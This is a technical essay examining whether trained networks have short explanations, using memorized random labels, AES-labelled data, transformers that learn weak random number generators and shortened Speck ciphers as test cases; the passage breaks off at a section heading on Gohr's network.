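This is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks. The algebra works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, including ones not used in training, and works equally well for an MLP that has learned a general rule.

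Garcia and colleagues also showed how to write a list of facts into an MLP without training. The first-layer weights are random, and the output weights are a sum of one term per fact. Each term combines the fact's answer with the hidden units' response to its question. Given a question, the MLP returns the right answer plus interference from all the other facts. With F facts, m hidden units and inputs of dimension d, the interference is at most about √(F log F / (md)), so retrieval works as long as there are somewhat fewer facts than weights. Every fact affects all the output weights, but the list and the random first layer still explain this MLP completely, because one pass through the list is enough to compute the output weights.

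Nobody has shown that gradient descent produces weights of this kind. If it did, a network that memorizes truly random labels would have a short and complete explanation.

### Telling memorized labels from general rules

Most networks contain both memorized items and general rules. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a memorized example, a small change in some directions ruins the answer. These directions differ from one example to the next, so each looks nearly flat when averaged over the whole dataset. A mechanism that many inputs share gives moderate curvature on all of them, so its average curvature is higher.

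They tested this on an image classifier with 86 million weights, trained on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. After they removed the flattest directions from two of its layers, the share of random labels that the network reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%. On the same images, its accuracy for the true labels rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, although it had never been trained on those labels. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

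After a similar edit, the language model OLMo-2 7B recited 3.4% of memorized passages exactly, down from 99.9%. But it kept only 66% to 74% of its original scores on mathematics tests, so flat directions hold more than memorized text. The method finds the part of the network where memorized items mostly are, but it can't recover the labels from the weights. In a network trained only on coin flips, that part could be most of what training added.

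### Is a lookup table an explanation?

A commenter on ARC's post about the no-coincidence conjecture asked whether "it learned a lookup table" would count as an explanation. This would mean that a network gets a low loss because it has stored a compressed version of its dataset and interpolates between the entries. The commenter pointed out that the explanation would have to contain the whole table, and expected the compression to be full of special cases.

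ARC gave a qualified yes. Its best guess was that an explanation would model the distribution of the network's internal activity and would also have built into it any regularities the network had simply absorbed from its data. The commenter accepted this but thought it would do little for safety, because even if we know that a network is a large collection of stored items, those items might still interact dangerously.

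Christiano comments that a function sampled at random has no explanation shorter than its own values, which is a reason to accept the table of labels as an explanation. ARC plans to learn the simplest facts it can find about the data, take them as given, and then explain mechanistically what the network does with them. When the labels are coin flips, those facts are the labels themselves. Christiano contrasts this case with networks that plan or make inferences, whose behavior depends on internal machinery that needs explaining.

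A counting argument supports his claim. Fewer than one in 2^20 lists of coin flips have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the list itself, so the chance that any program describes the million random labels in fewer than 999,980 bits is less than one in a million.

The labels take up about a tenth as much space as the weights. Storing the inputs would take 16 megabytes, far more than the weights, but a table doesn't need to store them. For example, a fixed scrambling rule can assign each input three positions in a table of 1.25 million bits. The label is the sum of the bits at those positions, modulo 2. A program can almost always fill in the table so that every label is correct. The table returns meaningless answers for strings outside the list.

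Such a table meets ARC's standard as far as the fit is concerned. It is much shorter than the weights, and an estimator can use it to look up how often the network outputs 1 on any selection of training examples, without running the network. The table can also be found by running the network once on each training input, which confirms every entry and takes less than 1% of the compute of a hundred epochs of training. This checks every case, so it requires no assumptions about unobserved behavior. The same table would work if a cipher had produced the labels.

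Under surprise accounting, the list adds as many bits as it removes, so the total stays at 1,000,000. But training selected the weights to match a million coin flips, which amounts to up to a million bits of selection. Under ARC's stopping rule, there is therefore no reason to look for a further explanation.

### Inputs outside the list

The matching sampling principle also covers questions about strings outside the list, such as how often the network outputs 1 on those that begin with a given 64 bits. An estimate based only on the list must nearly always be one half. If the network behaves like a random function outside the list, this estimate will be off by only about one part in ten billion. But if the network outputs 1 on 52% of the strings with one beginning and 47% of those with another, the estimate will be off by two or three percentage points, whereas an estimate from 10,000 random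 samples would typically be off by half a point.

The formula of Garcia and colleagues suggests one reason to expect such biases. If the hidden units respond to a new string much as they do to certain training strings, those strings' labels pull the output their way. Ravfogel and colleagues found that errors can also follow a pattern in networks too small to store all their facts. Between 78% and 84% of the errors were answers about the right subject but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% by chance.

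Nobody seems to have measured these biases in a network trained on random bit strings. The labels don't determine the biases, so an explanation would have to use the particular weights, and the list is short enough to leave room for that. No available estimator can turn a description of trained weights into accurate predictions within the time limit.

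## Networks trained on a secure pseudorandom function with a hidden key

Suppose someone labels the million strings using AES with a randomly drawn secret key instead of coin flips. A network that can memorize a million coin flips should be able to memorize these labels too. But these labels follow a short rule, which also determines the label of every string outside the list.

### Why the network cannot generalize

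The survey *Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen, 2017) begins with a challenge from Alan Turing. He had put a small program on a computer in Manchester that returned a number for any sixteen-digit number it was given, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a new one. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) showed how to build functions that resist this kind of prediction, assuming one-way functions exist.

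A pseudorandom function can be built from a secure pseudorandom generator that turns 128 bits into 256. The key is the root of a binary tree. The generator turns it into two 128-bit strings, one for each branch, then turns each of those into two more, and so on. A 128-bit input specifies a path from the root, left for each 0 and right for each 1, and the string at the end of the path is the function's value. The tree has 2^128 leaves, but computing one value takes only 128 calls to the generator.

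To prove the function secure, Goldreich and colleagues imagined filling one level of the tree with coin flips and computing everything below it with the generator. Filling the root gives the real function, because the key is itself random, and filling the leaves gives a truly random function. A tester that can tell these two functions apart must also tell apart the functions from some pair of neighboring levels. It could then distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, which would contradict the generator's security.

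A short argument connects security with learning. Let L be a training procedure that takes q labeled strings and returns a network. Suppose that, averaged over keys, the network predicts the AES label of a new random string with probability 1/2 + δ. Then the following tester can tell AES from a truly random function:

1. Ask for the labels of q random strings.
2. Train a network on them with L.
3. Ask for the label of one more random string and compare it with the network's prediction.
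4. Answer 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

If the labels come from AES, the tester answers 1 with probability 1/2 + δ. If they come from a truly random function, the last label is a fresh coin flip, which no network can predict, unless the last string was already in the training list. The chance of that is at most q/2^128, so

advantage of the tester ≥ δ − q/2^128

With a million labels, the correction is about 3 × 10^−33. The tester takes barely longer than the training, so if the training is feasible, the tester is too, and security requires δ to be negligible. Bogdanov and Rosen also prove this for learners that choose their own training inputs, so letting the network select the most useful inputs would not help.

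Even a very small advantage over guessing would count as an attack. If a network labeled 50.1% of new strings correctly, its accuracy on four million of them would be about four standard errors above 50%, which is very unlikely to be luck.

The proof does not depend on the architecture, the optimizer or the number of epochs. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant (1994) credit Goldreich and colleagues with the first result of this kind, which holds for any form of prediction rule. Kearns and Valiant extended it to much simpler functions, including those computed by shallow circuits of threshold gates, which they regard as simplified neural networks.

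Their argument treats an eavesdropper as a learning algorithm. In public-key cryptography anyone can encrypt, so the eavesdropper can produce as many pairs of messages and ciphertexts as she likes, and each pair is a labeled example of decryption. If she could learn from these examples to decrypt even slightly better than guessing, she could break RSA. Erickson's network, trained on fresh pairs of keys, was in the same position as the eavesdropper.

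Small networks can compute these functions even when no feasible training procedure can find the right weights. The hard-to-learn functions in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) need only one hidden layer, whose width can grow arbitrarily slowly with the length of the input.

More data would not help either, because there are already many times more labels than are needed to determine the key. Each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after 148 labels the chance that any wrong key still fits them all is about one in a million.

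A training run has too little computation to find the key. Suppose a run used 10^26 operations, about 2^86, which is on the scale of large language models. If every operation could test a key (a real test takes many operations), the run would cover one in every 3.4 trillion possible keys. If nothing works better than guessing keys, this would raise the expected accuracy on new labels by only about 1.5 × 10^−11 percentage points above 50%.

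All of this assumes that AES is secure, a conjecture that new attacks could overturn. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds, which researchers found with one of the company's models. The attack doesn't affect systems in use. If someone did break full AES, the same arguments would still apply to any other pseudorandom function that remained secure.

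### Comparing the weights

The tester in the proof looks at a single prediction, but it could examine anything about the trained network. Let D be any procedure that reads the weights and answers 1 or 0. It may also read the training data and a complete log of the training run. Suppose D answers 1 with probability p_AES when AES made the labels and p_coin when coin flips did. Asking for a million labels, training a network on them and running D on the result is then a tester against AES, with

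advantage = |p_AES − p_coin|

If both the training and D are feasible, so is the whole tester, and the two probabilities can differ only negligibly. So without the key, no feasible test can distinguish weights trained on AES labels from weights trained on coin flips. D could be a statistic of the weights, a measurement of curvature or a search for known circuits. It could even be a team of interpretability researchers with a data center, assuming their combined work is a feasible computation.

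This is deduced from the security of AES, and nobody has tested it on trained networks. It predicts that networks would memorize AES labels at the same number of bits per weight as coin flips, and in the same number of epochs. *Memorization in image classification* examines how often networks trained separately on the same random labels agree on inputs they have not seen. For a given architecture and set of strings, that rate would also be the same for AES labels as for coin flips. Any clear difference in these results could be used to attack AES.

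The argument also limits how many AES labels a network can fit. With 300,000 weights of 32 bits each, there are at most 2^9,600,000 settings of the weights. If the labels were 10 million coin flips, the chance that any setting fits all of them would be at most 2^−400,000. If feasible training fitted 10 million AES labels, it would therefore distinguish them from coin flips, which is impossible if AES is secure. So feasible training can't use the hidden rule to fit more labels than the weights could store as a list.

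Someone who has the key can tell the two kinds of network apart by running each one on the million training strings and comparing its answers with the AES outputs. The network trained on AES labels matches every time, and the one trained on coin flips matches about half the time. But this test only recovers the training labels. The key can affect the weights only through those labels, because nothing else in the training procedure depends on it. If a million coin flips had happened to match the AES labels, training with the same random seed would have produced the same weights. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could learn more about the key from the weights than the training data already reveals.

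### The key as a certificate

The labels themselves do differ in one way, because only the AES labels have a short description, the cipher with its key.

This difference is easy to check with the key. A verifier V receives the million strings, their labels and a 128-bit certificate π. V encrypts each string using π as the key, and accepts if every label matches. The million encryptions take an ordinary computer about a second. If AES produced the labels, V accepts when π is the true key, but if coin flips produced them, almost certainly none of the 2^128 possible certificates makes V accept.

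V separates AES labels from coin flips almost perfectly, but this doesn't break the cipher, because V needs the key and a tester in the security game isn't given it. A tester that ran V on a guessed key would succeed once in 2^128 tries.

The security definition allows a tester some prepared advice, but that advice has to exist before anyone draws the key, so it can't depend on the key. V's certificate comes afterward and may depend on everything, including the key.

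A problem belongs to the class NP if a fast verifier can check a proposed solution, whether or not anyone can find one quickly. Finding a key that fits a list of labels is such a problem. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that if P equaled NP, meaning that every problem with a fast verifier also had a fast solver, pseudorandom functions could not exist. A tester could quickly search for a consistent key and answer 1 if it found one.

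ARC's no-coincidence conjecture requires only that a suitable π exist for every surprising circuit, not that anyone be able to find it, so a hidden key does not contradict it. If the surprising fact is that a short rule produces the labels, the key is a short certificate for that fact, and V almost never accepts labels generated by coin flips.

An explanation can also be hard to check even when it is easy to find. ARC gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An explainer with access to the search can identify the weights as a lucky draw, but it has no short way to prove this to an estimator. ARC lets the explainer assert it without proof. In an extreme version, each setting of the weights gives a different random function, and someone picks the function whose average is farthest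 from one half. ARC calculates that an estimator that had to check the claim would need about |θ| times as long, where |θ| is the size of the weights.

The AES key is the reverse of this. V can check it in a second, but no explainer can find it.

### Structure that a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. Let X be random data of n bits. A model is a program P that gives every n-bit string a probability and can also draw samples, both within a time limit T. Using the model, someone can encode a string x in about log2(1/P(x)) bits, so the model and the encoded data together take up

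|P| + average of log2(1/P(X))

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. Let P* be the model that makes this total smallest. Its length |P*| is the *epiplexity* of X, and the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it is the *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the regularities that are worth writing into the model, and time-bounded entropy measures what the model still can't predict.

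A string of n coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because the best model is a tiny program that gives every string the same probability. Its time-bounded entropy is about n bits. A string that repeats 01 has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. Data has large epiplexity only if it contains many regularities that a fast program can use, as natural images and some cellular automata seem to.

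For a secure generator G that stretches k random bits into n, Finzi and colleagues proved that

n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c

epiplexity ≤ c + nε

for polynomial time limits, where ε is the largest advantage any feasible tester can have and c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. The AES labels of a fixed list of strings are the output of such a generator, with the key as the seed. For a million labels, the time-bounded entropy is therefore at least about 999,998 bits, and the epiplexity is no more than a small constant.

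For any feasible model P and whole number t, the proof builds a tester that answers 1 if P encodes the string in at most n − t bits, saving at least t bits. The probabilities that P assigns add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can be encoded this briefly. A string of coin flips is one of them with probability at most 2^−t, and because the generator is secure, its output is one of them with probability at most 2^−t + ε. Adding these probabilities over t from 1 to n shows that the average saving is at most 1 + nε bits. So no feasible model saves more than about one bit in a million on average, and the simplest model, which treats the labels as coin flips, is close to the best.

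Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit, gives a very different answer. Finzi and colleagues note that it is at most k + c for the output of a generator. For the AES labels, given the list of strings, it comes to a few kilobytes for the 128-bit key and the cipher's program. The measures disagree because someone can choose the shortest program after seeing the labels and write the key into it, while the model that defines epiplexity has to do well on average over all keys.

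If the key is fixed in advance and the same definition is applied to the labels it produces, the best model can contain the key and so predict every label. The total length of the model and encoded data then falls from about a million bits to a few kilobytes, and the time-bounded entropy can be no larger than that.

Finzi and colleagues use models with a stored key to prove that data with growing epiplexity exists. Their data consists of pairs, each containing a random input and its value under a pseudorandom function with a fixed key. They use a counting argument to show that for at least one key, which they don't identify, no sufficiently short program describes such pairs as well as a program that contains the key. The guaranteed epiplexity grows only logarithmically with the length of the data.

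Epiplexity therefore limits a model's running time but not the time taken to find the model. With a fixed key, the definition counts structure that nobody without the key could discover. The version averaged over keys describes what a person without the key can learn.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. One of their estimates is the area between the loss curve and the final loss when every training step uses fresh data. On fresh AES labels, the loss of a well-calibrated network would stay at one bit per label, so the estimated epiplexity would be close to zero. On a repeated list, the loss would fall because the network would memorize the labels, but Finzi and colleagues designed the estimate for fresh data.

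### Does the hidden key refute the matching sampling principle?

The principle requires an explanation, not necessarily the shortest, that is not much longer than the weights. A list of the labels always meets this limit, since a network can't fit more AES labels than its weights could hold as a list.

A list alone may not be enough to predict what the network does on other strings. To make those predictions, an explainer E follows the training and writes an explanation π, and an estimator G uses π to estimate how often the network outputs 1 on strings with a given beginning. Suppose that E and G already match sampling for networks trained on coin flips. We then run E and G unchanged on a network trained on AES labels.

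If they did noticeably worse, a tester could use the larger errors to tell AES labels from coin flips. The tester would ask for labels, train the network, run E and G, and check G's estimates against averages over many more random strings than G had time for. If G had time for 10,000 runs of the network, for example, the tester could use 100 million. Any feasible method that explains networks trained on coin flips must therefore explain these networks about equally well, without knowing the key.

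This argument applies only to errors large enough for a feasible computation to measure. It holds on average over keys, just as the findable version of the principle holds on average over random seeds. It is also conditional, because nobody has an E and G that work for trained networks of this kind. But if the findable principle fails here for measurable errors, it also fails for coin flips, so the hidden key is not the cause.

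The hidden key does refute a stronger claim, that one can always find the shortest explanation with about as much compute as training took. Under surprise accounting, the list of labels has a total of 1,000,000 bits. A 4-kilobyte cipher program and the key total about 32,000 bits and leave no surprise about the labels. Whether they also explain the weights is a separate question. Someone without the key who followed ARC's stopping rule would settle for the list, although an explanation of the labels some thirty times shorter exists.

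When ARC proposed using compressed weights as explanations, it left open whether an explainer working alongside training could find the compression. If someone filled in the weights from AES output and kept the key secret, no feasible explainer could find it. But an estimator that works on truly random weights would also work on these without the compression, because a measurable failure would give a way to tell AES output from random bits.

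This example also doesn't refute Christiano's riskier bet that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Training finds a network that fits a list, and the list is available to explain the fit. The hidden rule behind the labels is a different phenomenon, and the person who created it by drawing a key and encrypting a million strings already has the explanation. A counterexample would need a computation that produces structure no one can explain, even when they can see all of its steps.

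### Secret keys, published keys and hashes

Much of this depends on who knows the labeling rule. Suppose one person labels the strings using a secret AES key, another uses a published key, and a third uses the first bit of each string's SHA-3 hash, which has no key, as its label. Each then trains a network by ordinary gradient descent on the strings and labels alone.

| Source of the labels | Can an outsider find the short rule? | Can ordinary training beat chance on new strings? |
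|---|---|---|
| AES with a secret key | No, if AES is secure | No, if AES is secure |
| AES with a published key | Yes, by reading the file | No, if AES is secure and training ignores the file |
| SHA-3 without a key | Yes, by trying well-known hashes | Almost certainly not, but the proof does not apply |

Publishing the key gives everyone the short rule for the labels. The training procedure never reads the published key, so it produces the same weights as it would if the key had stayed secret, and the network still fails on new strings. The weights alone therefore don't determine whether someone can find an explanation for the labels, because that also depends on what the person knows.

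A learner that does read the file can generalize perfectly by ignoring the training data and returning a program that contains AES and the published key. This does not contradict the unlearnability proof, which assumes that the key is chosen at random and hidden from both the learner and the tester.

SHA-3 has no secret key, so a program that computes the hash is a perfect learner for this one function. Cryptographers still often analyze protocols as if a public hash were a random function, an approach called the random-oracle model. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that a real hash loses the properties of a random function once the tester has its description.

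It would be astonishing if gradient descent discovered SHA-3 from a million labels, because no known method finds such a rule without already having it as a candidate. That is a weaker reason than a proof based on the security of a keyed function. Such a proof does apply if a secret key is mixed into the hash, provided that the keyed hash is a secure pseudorandom function.

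## Transformers that learn weak random number generators

Simulations and games need numbers that look random but rarely need them to resist an attacker, so they often use generators that are simpler and faster than AES. Transformers have learned to predict several of these generators, including on sequences that were not in their training data, so their weights must hold more than memorized answers. No feasible training would let a network predict unseen sequences from a secure generator.

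### The linear congruential generator

A linear congruential generator computes each number from the one before it:

x_(t+1) = (a × x_t + c) mod m

Here m is the modulus, a is the multiplier, c is the increment, and "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a first number of 1, the sequence is

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then it starts again. Every number from 0 to 15 appears once before the sequence repeats. When m is 4 or a larger power of two, this happens exactly when c is odd and a − 1 is a multiple of 4.

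The numbers alternate between odd and even, though they look disordered. In binary, the last bit repeats every 2 steps, the second-to-last every 4 and the third-to-last every 8. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) prove in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* that the k-th lowest bit of such generators repeats every 2^k steps. The higher bits never affect the lower ones, so the lowest k bits form a smaller generator with modulus 2^k.

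There are several ways to predict such a sequence. Anyone who knows the modulus can work out a and c from three numbers in a row. In the example, the first two changes are 8 − 1 = 7 and 11 − 8 = 3, so 7a must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 16, which gives a = 5 and then c = 3. Another way is to double the number two places before the next one and subtract the number four places before it, which doesn't require finding a or c. After 1, 8, 11, 10, this gives 2 × 11 − 1 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 16, and 5 is the correct next number.

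The second method works for every generator with m = 16 that runs through all 16 numbers, and a short calculation extends it to larger powers of two. Take numbers that are r = 2^k steps apart. The differences between them are multiples of 2^k, and each difference is a^r times the previous one, mod m. Since a^r − 1 is a multiple of 2^(k+2), successive differences are equal up to a multiple of 2^(2k+2). Once r is at least half the square root of m, that is a multiple of m, so

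x_t = 2x_(t−r) − x_(t−2r) (mod m)

holds exactly. A network that predicts the sequence correctly could be using the original recurrence, this rule or something else, and only its weights and internal activity can settle which.

### What the networks do instead

Tao and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from many generators with the same modulus but different multipliers and increments. They tested the transformers on multipliers and increments that had not appeared in training, so a network had to infer everything specific to a generator from the earlier numbers in its sequence. For m = 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head was enough. Each of the 2,048 numbers was a separate token, and the input did not indicate which numbers were even or what their binary digits were.

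The network learned the binary digits anyway. Its embeddings separate odd numbers from even ones along the direction in which they vary most. The next two directions separate the numbers by their remainder mod 4, and other directions do the same for higher powers of two.

The attention head uses this to exploit the short periods. To predict the number at position t, it attends most strongly to the number 2^k steps earlier, where 2^k is the largest power of two that fits in the context. The two numbers have the same lowest k bits, so the network can copy them. Accuracy therefore rises in steps, at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as the network gets more bits right.

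With 128 earlier numbers, copying supplies only 7 of the 11 bits, and guessing the other four would succeed one time in 16. Tao and colleagues propose that the network gets the higher bits from the simpler sequence formed by numbers 2^k steps apart. They tested this by hiding every position except the one that received the most attention. The network could still copy the low bits but could no longer predict the higher ones. Restoring the position with the second most attention, 2^(k−1) steps back, improved the copying, but predictions of the higher bits remained poor. The network must therefore also need the weaker attention it gives to positions in between.

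Those two strongest positions are at the distances the doubling rule uses, but the masking test shows that the network depends on more than these two numbers. Tao and colleagues don't give a formula for how it combines the rest, but they found that each hidden unit in the MLP responds to target numbers at regular intervals, and that adding up many units makes the correct number stand out.

For larger moduli, they split each number into bytes and trained two-layer networks on about a million sequences. These networks learned generators with moduli up to 2^32. The number of earlier values they needed for 100% accuracy grew roughly as m^0.25, so a modulus 16 times as large required about twice the context. Solving for a and c takes three numbers at any size, so the networks were evidently doing something else. (A version of the doubling rule with four terms would also need context that grows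 as m^0.25. A version with five terms would need less, so the match is only weak evidence that the networks use such a rule.)

The outcome also depends on the random seed. At m = 2^32, only one of five networks reached 100% accuracy and stayed there as the sequence went on. At m = 2^20, every network did, but they needed different amounts of context. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not apply to another, even if both learned from the same data.

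In a harder version of the task, the modulus varied too, and the networks had to predict sequences with moduli they had never seen. This took at least three layers. Heads in the first layer specialized in remainders mod small primes, or products of them. For m = 2,352, which is 2^4 × 3 × 7^2, disabling one of these heads left the network unable to predict the base-7 digits, though it still predicted the base-2 and base-3 digits better than chance.

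Another head attended to the largest numbers so far, which gives a rough estimate of the modulus. When the modulus was 2,048, the head's output was closest to the embedding of 2,033. When Tao and colleagues replaced this output with the output from a sequence whose modulus was 1,024, the network often switched to predicting numbers below 1,024. This switch is good evidence that the head estimates the modulus. They write that it is still unclear how the network computes the higher digits.

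### Adding shifts, XORs and rotations

A permuted congruential generator keeps its linear congruential sequence hidden and outputs a scrambled part of each number. The hidden number is the generator's state. In one variant with a 16-bit state and 8-bit outputs, the state

01110010 11010110

produces an output in two steps:

1. Shift the left half over the right half and combine them by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The result is 10100100.
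2. Read the first three bits of the state, 011, as the number 3, and rotate the result three places to the right, so that bits leaving at one end return at the other. The output is 10010100, or 148.

The XOR mixes the high bits of the state, which repeat slowly, into the low bits, which repeat quickly. The rotation then moves bits to positions that depend on the top bits of the state, so every output bit takes the full 2^16 steps to repeat. Other variants shift by a different amount, keep a different part of the state, or slide the output window instead of rotating its contents. A truncated generator outputs the top bits unchanged.

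In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers with up to 52 million weights on these generators, with moduli from 2^14 to 2^22. They again tested on multipliers and increments that were not in the training data. At m = 2^16, networks trained on a single variant were nearly perfect after seeing 128 outputs. A network trained on all the variants needed more outputs because it also had to identify the variant, but its accuracy passed 90% on each after 512 outputs.

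A network predicted the 256th bit of a truncated generator with m = 2^16 with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the generator output only the top bit of its state at each step.

When the training data included more combinations of multiplier and increment, accuracy on the training sequences fell at the 64th output, while accuracy on new sequences rose at the 128th. Tao and Barkeshli interpret this as a shift from memorizing sequences to a more general method. At m = 2^16, about a million of the more than 500 million valid combinations were enough.

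For the XOR-and-rotate variant above, the context needed for 90% accuracy grew as half the square root of m, from 128 outputs at 2^16 to 1,024 at 2^22, much faster than for the plain linear generator. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used library for scientific computing, is the same variant with a 128-bit state. If the square-root rule held at that size, a network would need about 9 × 10^18 outputs, nearly 300 years' worth at a billion per second, to predict the next one with 90% accuracy.

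NumPy's generator is still not secure. Tao and Barkeshli cite a conventional attack that recovers its state from 64 outputs, though the attacker must already know the multiplier and may need 20,000 hours of processor time. Their networks work without being given the multiplier, but only on much smaller generators.

### Learning small generators first

At m = 2^20, training from random weights stalled. After 75,000 steps, accuracy at the 640th output was 4%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Tao and Barkeshli overcame this with a curriculum, training on easier examples first. They started from a network trained on m = 2^18 and initially drew 1% of the new training sequences from that smaller modulus, gradually reducing the share to zero. Accuracy rose to 97%. A network for m = 2^22, starting from the 2^20 network, reached 93% at its last position.

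The curriculum seems to help because much of what a network learns about a small generator also holds for a larger one. Tao and Barkeshli tracked the weights during training and found that the embeddings reached a usable form first, and the deeper layers changed faster afterward. A network that starts with trained embeddings can skip most of that first phase. The direct training run stalled within a fixed budget, but a longer run might have succeeded.

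Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, found a similar effect with simpler sequences, in which each number is a weighted sum of earlier ones mod 127. They trained networks on several such rules at once without labeling which sequence followed which rule. The networks could learn only a few rules when all of them were present from the start, but a four-layer network learned ten when they added one rule at a time.

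A curriculum could help explain the weights. An explainer working alongside training, as ARC proposes, could first find the structure of a small network, then follow how training adapts it to a larger modulus. Nobody appears to have tried this.

### How much of the behavior is explained

For the permuted generators, Tao and Barkeshli mainly analyzed the embeddings. In a network trained on the XOR-and-rotate variant, the 256 possible outputs form 18 clusters, and rotating an output's bits keeps it in the same cluster. For example, 00001111, 00011110 and 11000011 are in one cluster. The direction in which the embeddings vary most corresponds to the number of zeros in an output, and the second to the number of separate runs of zeros. Neither number changes under rotation, so the clusters reflect a symmetry of the generator. The same grouping appears at larger moduli, which fits with the benefit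 of starting from a smaller network.

The clusters describe only a small part of the embeddings. The first four directions together account for about 15% of the variation, and Tao and Barkeshli found no clear meaning for the fifth and sixth. They also did not test whether later layers use the clusters to make predictions.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) shows why such a test is needed. Darade and Thorat trained transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The textbook formula divides N by B^D, and a simple linear readout recovered this quotient very accurately from the network's activity at the token for D. They then replaced what the output positions read from that token with the corresponding activity from a different problem. The answer changed when the other problem had a different D, but never when it differed only in N or B.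 The quotient depends on all three, so the output positions were not reading it from that token, even though it was present there.

The accuracy of the permuted-generator networks also jumps at powers of two, and their first-layer attention is strongest at distances such as 64, 128 and 256. Tao and Barkeshli infer that some patterns in the bits survive the scrambling, but say they have not studied exactly what these are.

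One possible mechanism relies on a pattern in the hidden state. When m = 2^16, the lower halves of any two states 128 steps apart differ only in their top bit, whatever the multiplier and increment. The output combines the lower half with the upper half, so an output from 128 steps earlier carries information about the current one. In general, this relation appears at a distance of half the square root of m, which is also the amount of context the networks need. No one has tested whether the networks use this relation, and it would not explain how they undo the XOR and the rotation. Tao and Barkeshli leave fully explaining the mechanism to future work.

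*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) proves that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can have weights that apply a recurrence directly, by multiplying by a fixed a, adding a fixed c and taking the remainder. Li and Zeng also trained transformers to near-perfect accuracy on output from the Mersenne Twister, another common generator, but they measured accuracy on the training data, so the networks may have memorized that data.

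The Mersenne Twister provides a better example of weights that match the source. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier neural network whose trained weights revealed that each new state depends on the states 624, 623 and 227 steps before it, exactly the three that the generator's definition combines.

Chen and colleagues found that training can favor a different rule from the one that generated the data. If each number is the sum of the previous three, it also equals twice the previous number minus the number four places back. This second rule uses two numbers instead of three, but it needs one more number before it can start. Networks readily learned shortcuts like this and then did badly on the first few predictions, where only the original rule works. When Chen and colleagues gave the first prediction 40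 times as much weight in the loss, the networks learned the original rule. When a shortcut needed many more numbers to start, they tended to learn the original rule even without the extra weight.

The account of the one-layer network for m = 2,048 is the most complete by ARC's standard, but it is not an efficient explanation. It covers the low bits and predicts where accuracy will jump, but an estimator would also need a description of how the network calculates the high bits, including how often it gets them wrong. For the permuted generators, the published analysis identifies some of what the network represents, but not enough for any estimator to predict the network's accuracy.

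In these cases, an explainer could easily find the hidden key, meaning the parameters behind any one sequence, within the budget that ARC allows. By Tao and Barkeshli's formulas, training a network for m = 2^16 takes about 2 × 10^18 operations. Someone who knows the variant could test every multiplier, increment and starting state against a given sequence in about 4 × 10^12 operations, roughly 500,000 times fewer. But the network predicts sequences with many different parameters, and its method for doing so still lacks an explanation.

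## Networks that detect patterns in shortened ciphers

The generators that transformers learned to predict were weak from the start, but a strong block cipher can also be made weak by leaving out most of its rounds. After a few rounds, the output still contains patterns that a network can learn. Each further round makes these patterns fainter, so the number of rounds controls how hard the data is to learn. Nobody knows of a usable pattern in the output of a well-designed cipher with all its rounds.

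The best-studied example is Speck32/64, a small cipher that the US National Security Agency published in 2013 for cheap devices. Researchers trained networks to detect patterns in shortened versions of it, then spent years working out what the networks had learned.

### Rounds and differences

Speck32/64 encrypts 32-bit blocks with a 64-bit key in 22 rounds. It splits the block into two 16-bit halves, and each round has two steps:

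1. Rotate the left half seven places to the right, add the right half to it modulo 2^16, and XOR the sum with a round key. This gives the new left half.
2. Rotate the old right half two places to the left and XOR it with the new left half. This gives the new right half.

Differential cryptanalysis is a standard way to look for patterns in such a cipher. The analyst encrypts two blocks that differ in a chosen way and tracks their XOR difference through the cipher. The secret key cancels out of this difference, because (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′. Rotation only moves the differing bits. In Speck, addition is the only step whose effect on the difference is uncertain, because the carries depend on the values being added.

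The 4-bit numbers 0100 and 0101 have a difference of 0001. Adding 2 to both gives 0110 and 0111, which have the same difference, but adding 3 gives 0111 and 1000, whose difference is 1111. If the number added is random, the difference is 0001 half the time, 0011 a quarter of the time, and 0111 or 1111 an eighth of the time each. The other twelve values never occur, whereas two unrelated random numbers produce all sixteen differences equally often. A tester that labels a pair "related" whenever its difference is one of those four values correctly classifies every related pair and three quarters of the unrelated ones, or 87.5% overall.

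A differential is an input difference together with an output difference, and its probability is how often the first leads to the second. More rounds spread the probability over more output differences. If two Speck blocks differ in one particular bit, their difference after one round is always the same. After two rounds it has eight possible values, the most likely with probability 1/2. After five rounds, the most likely path has a probability of 1 in 8,192, which is still far higher than the probability of any given difference between random blocks, about 1 in 4 billion.

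### Gohr's network

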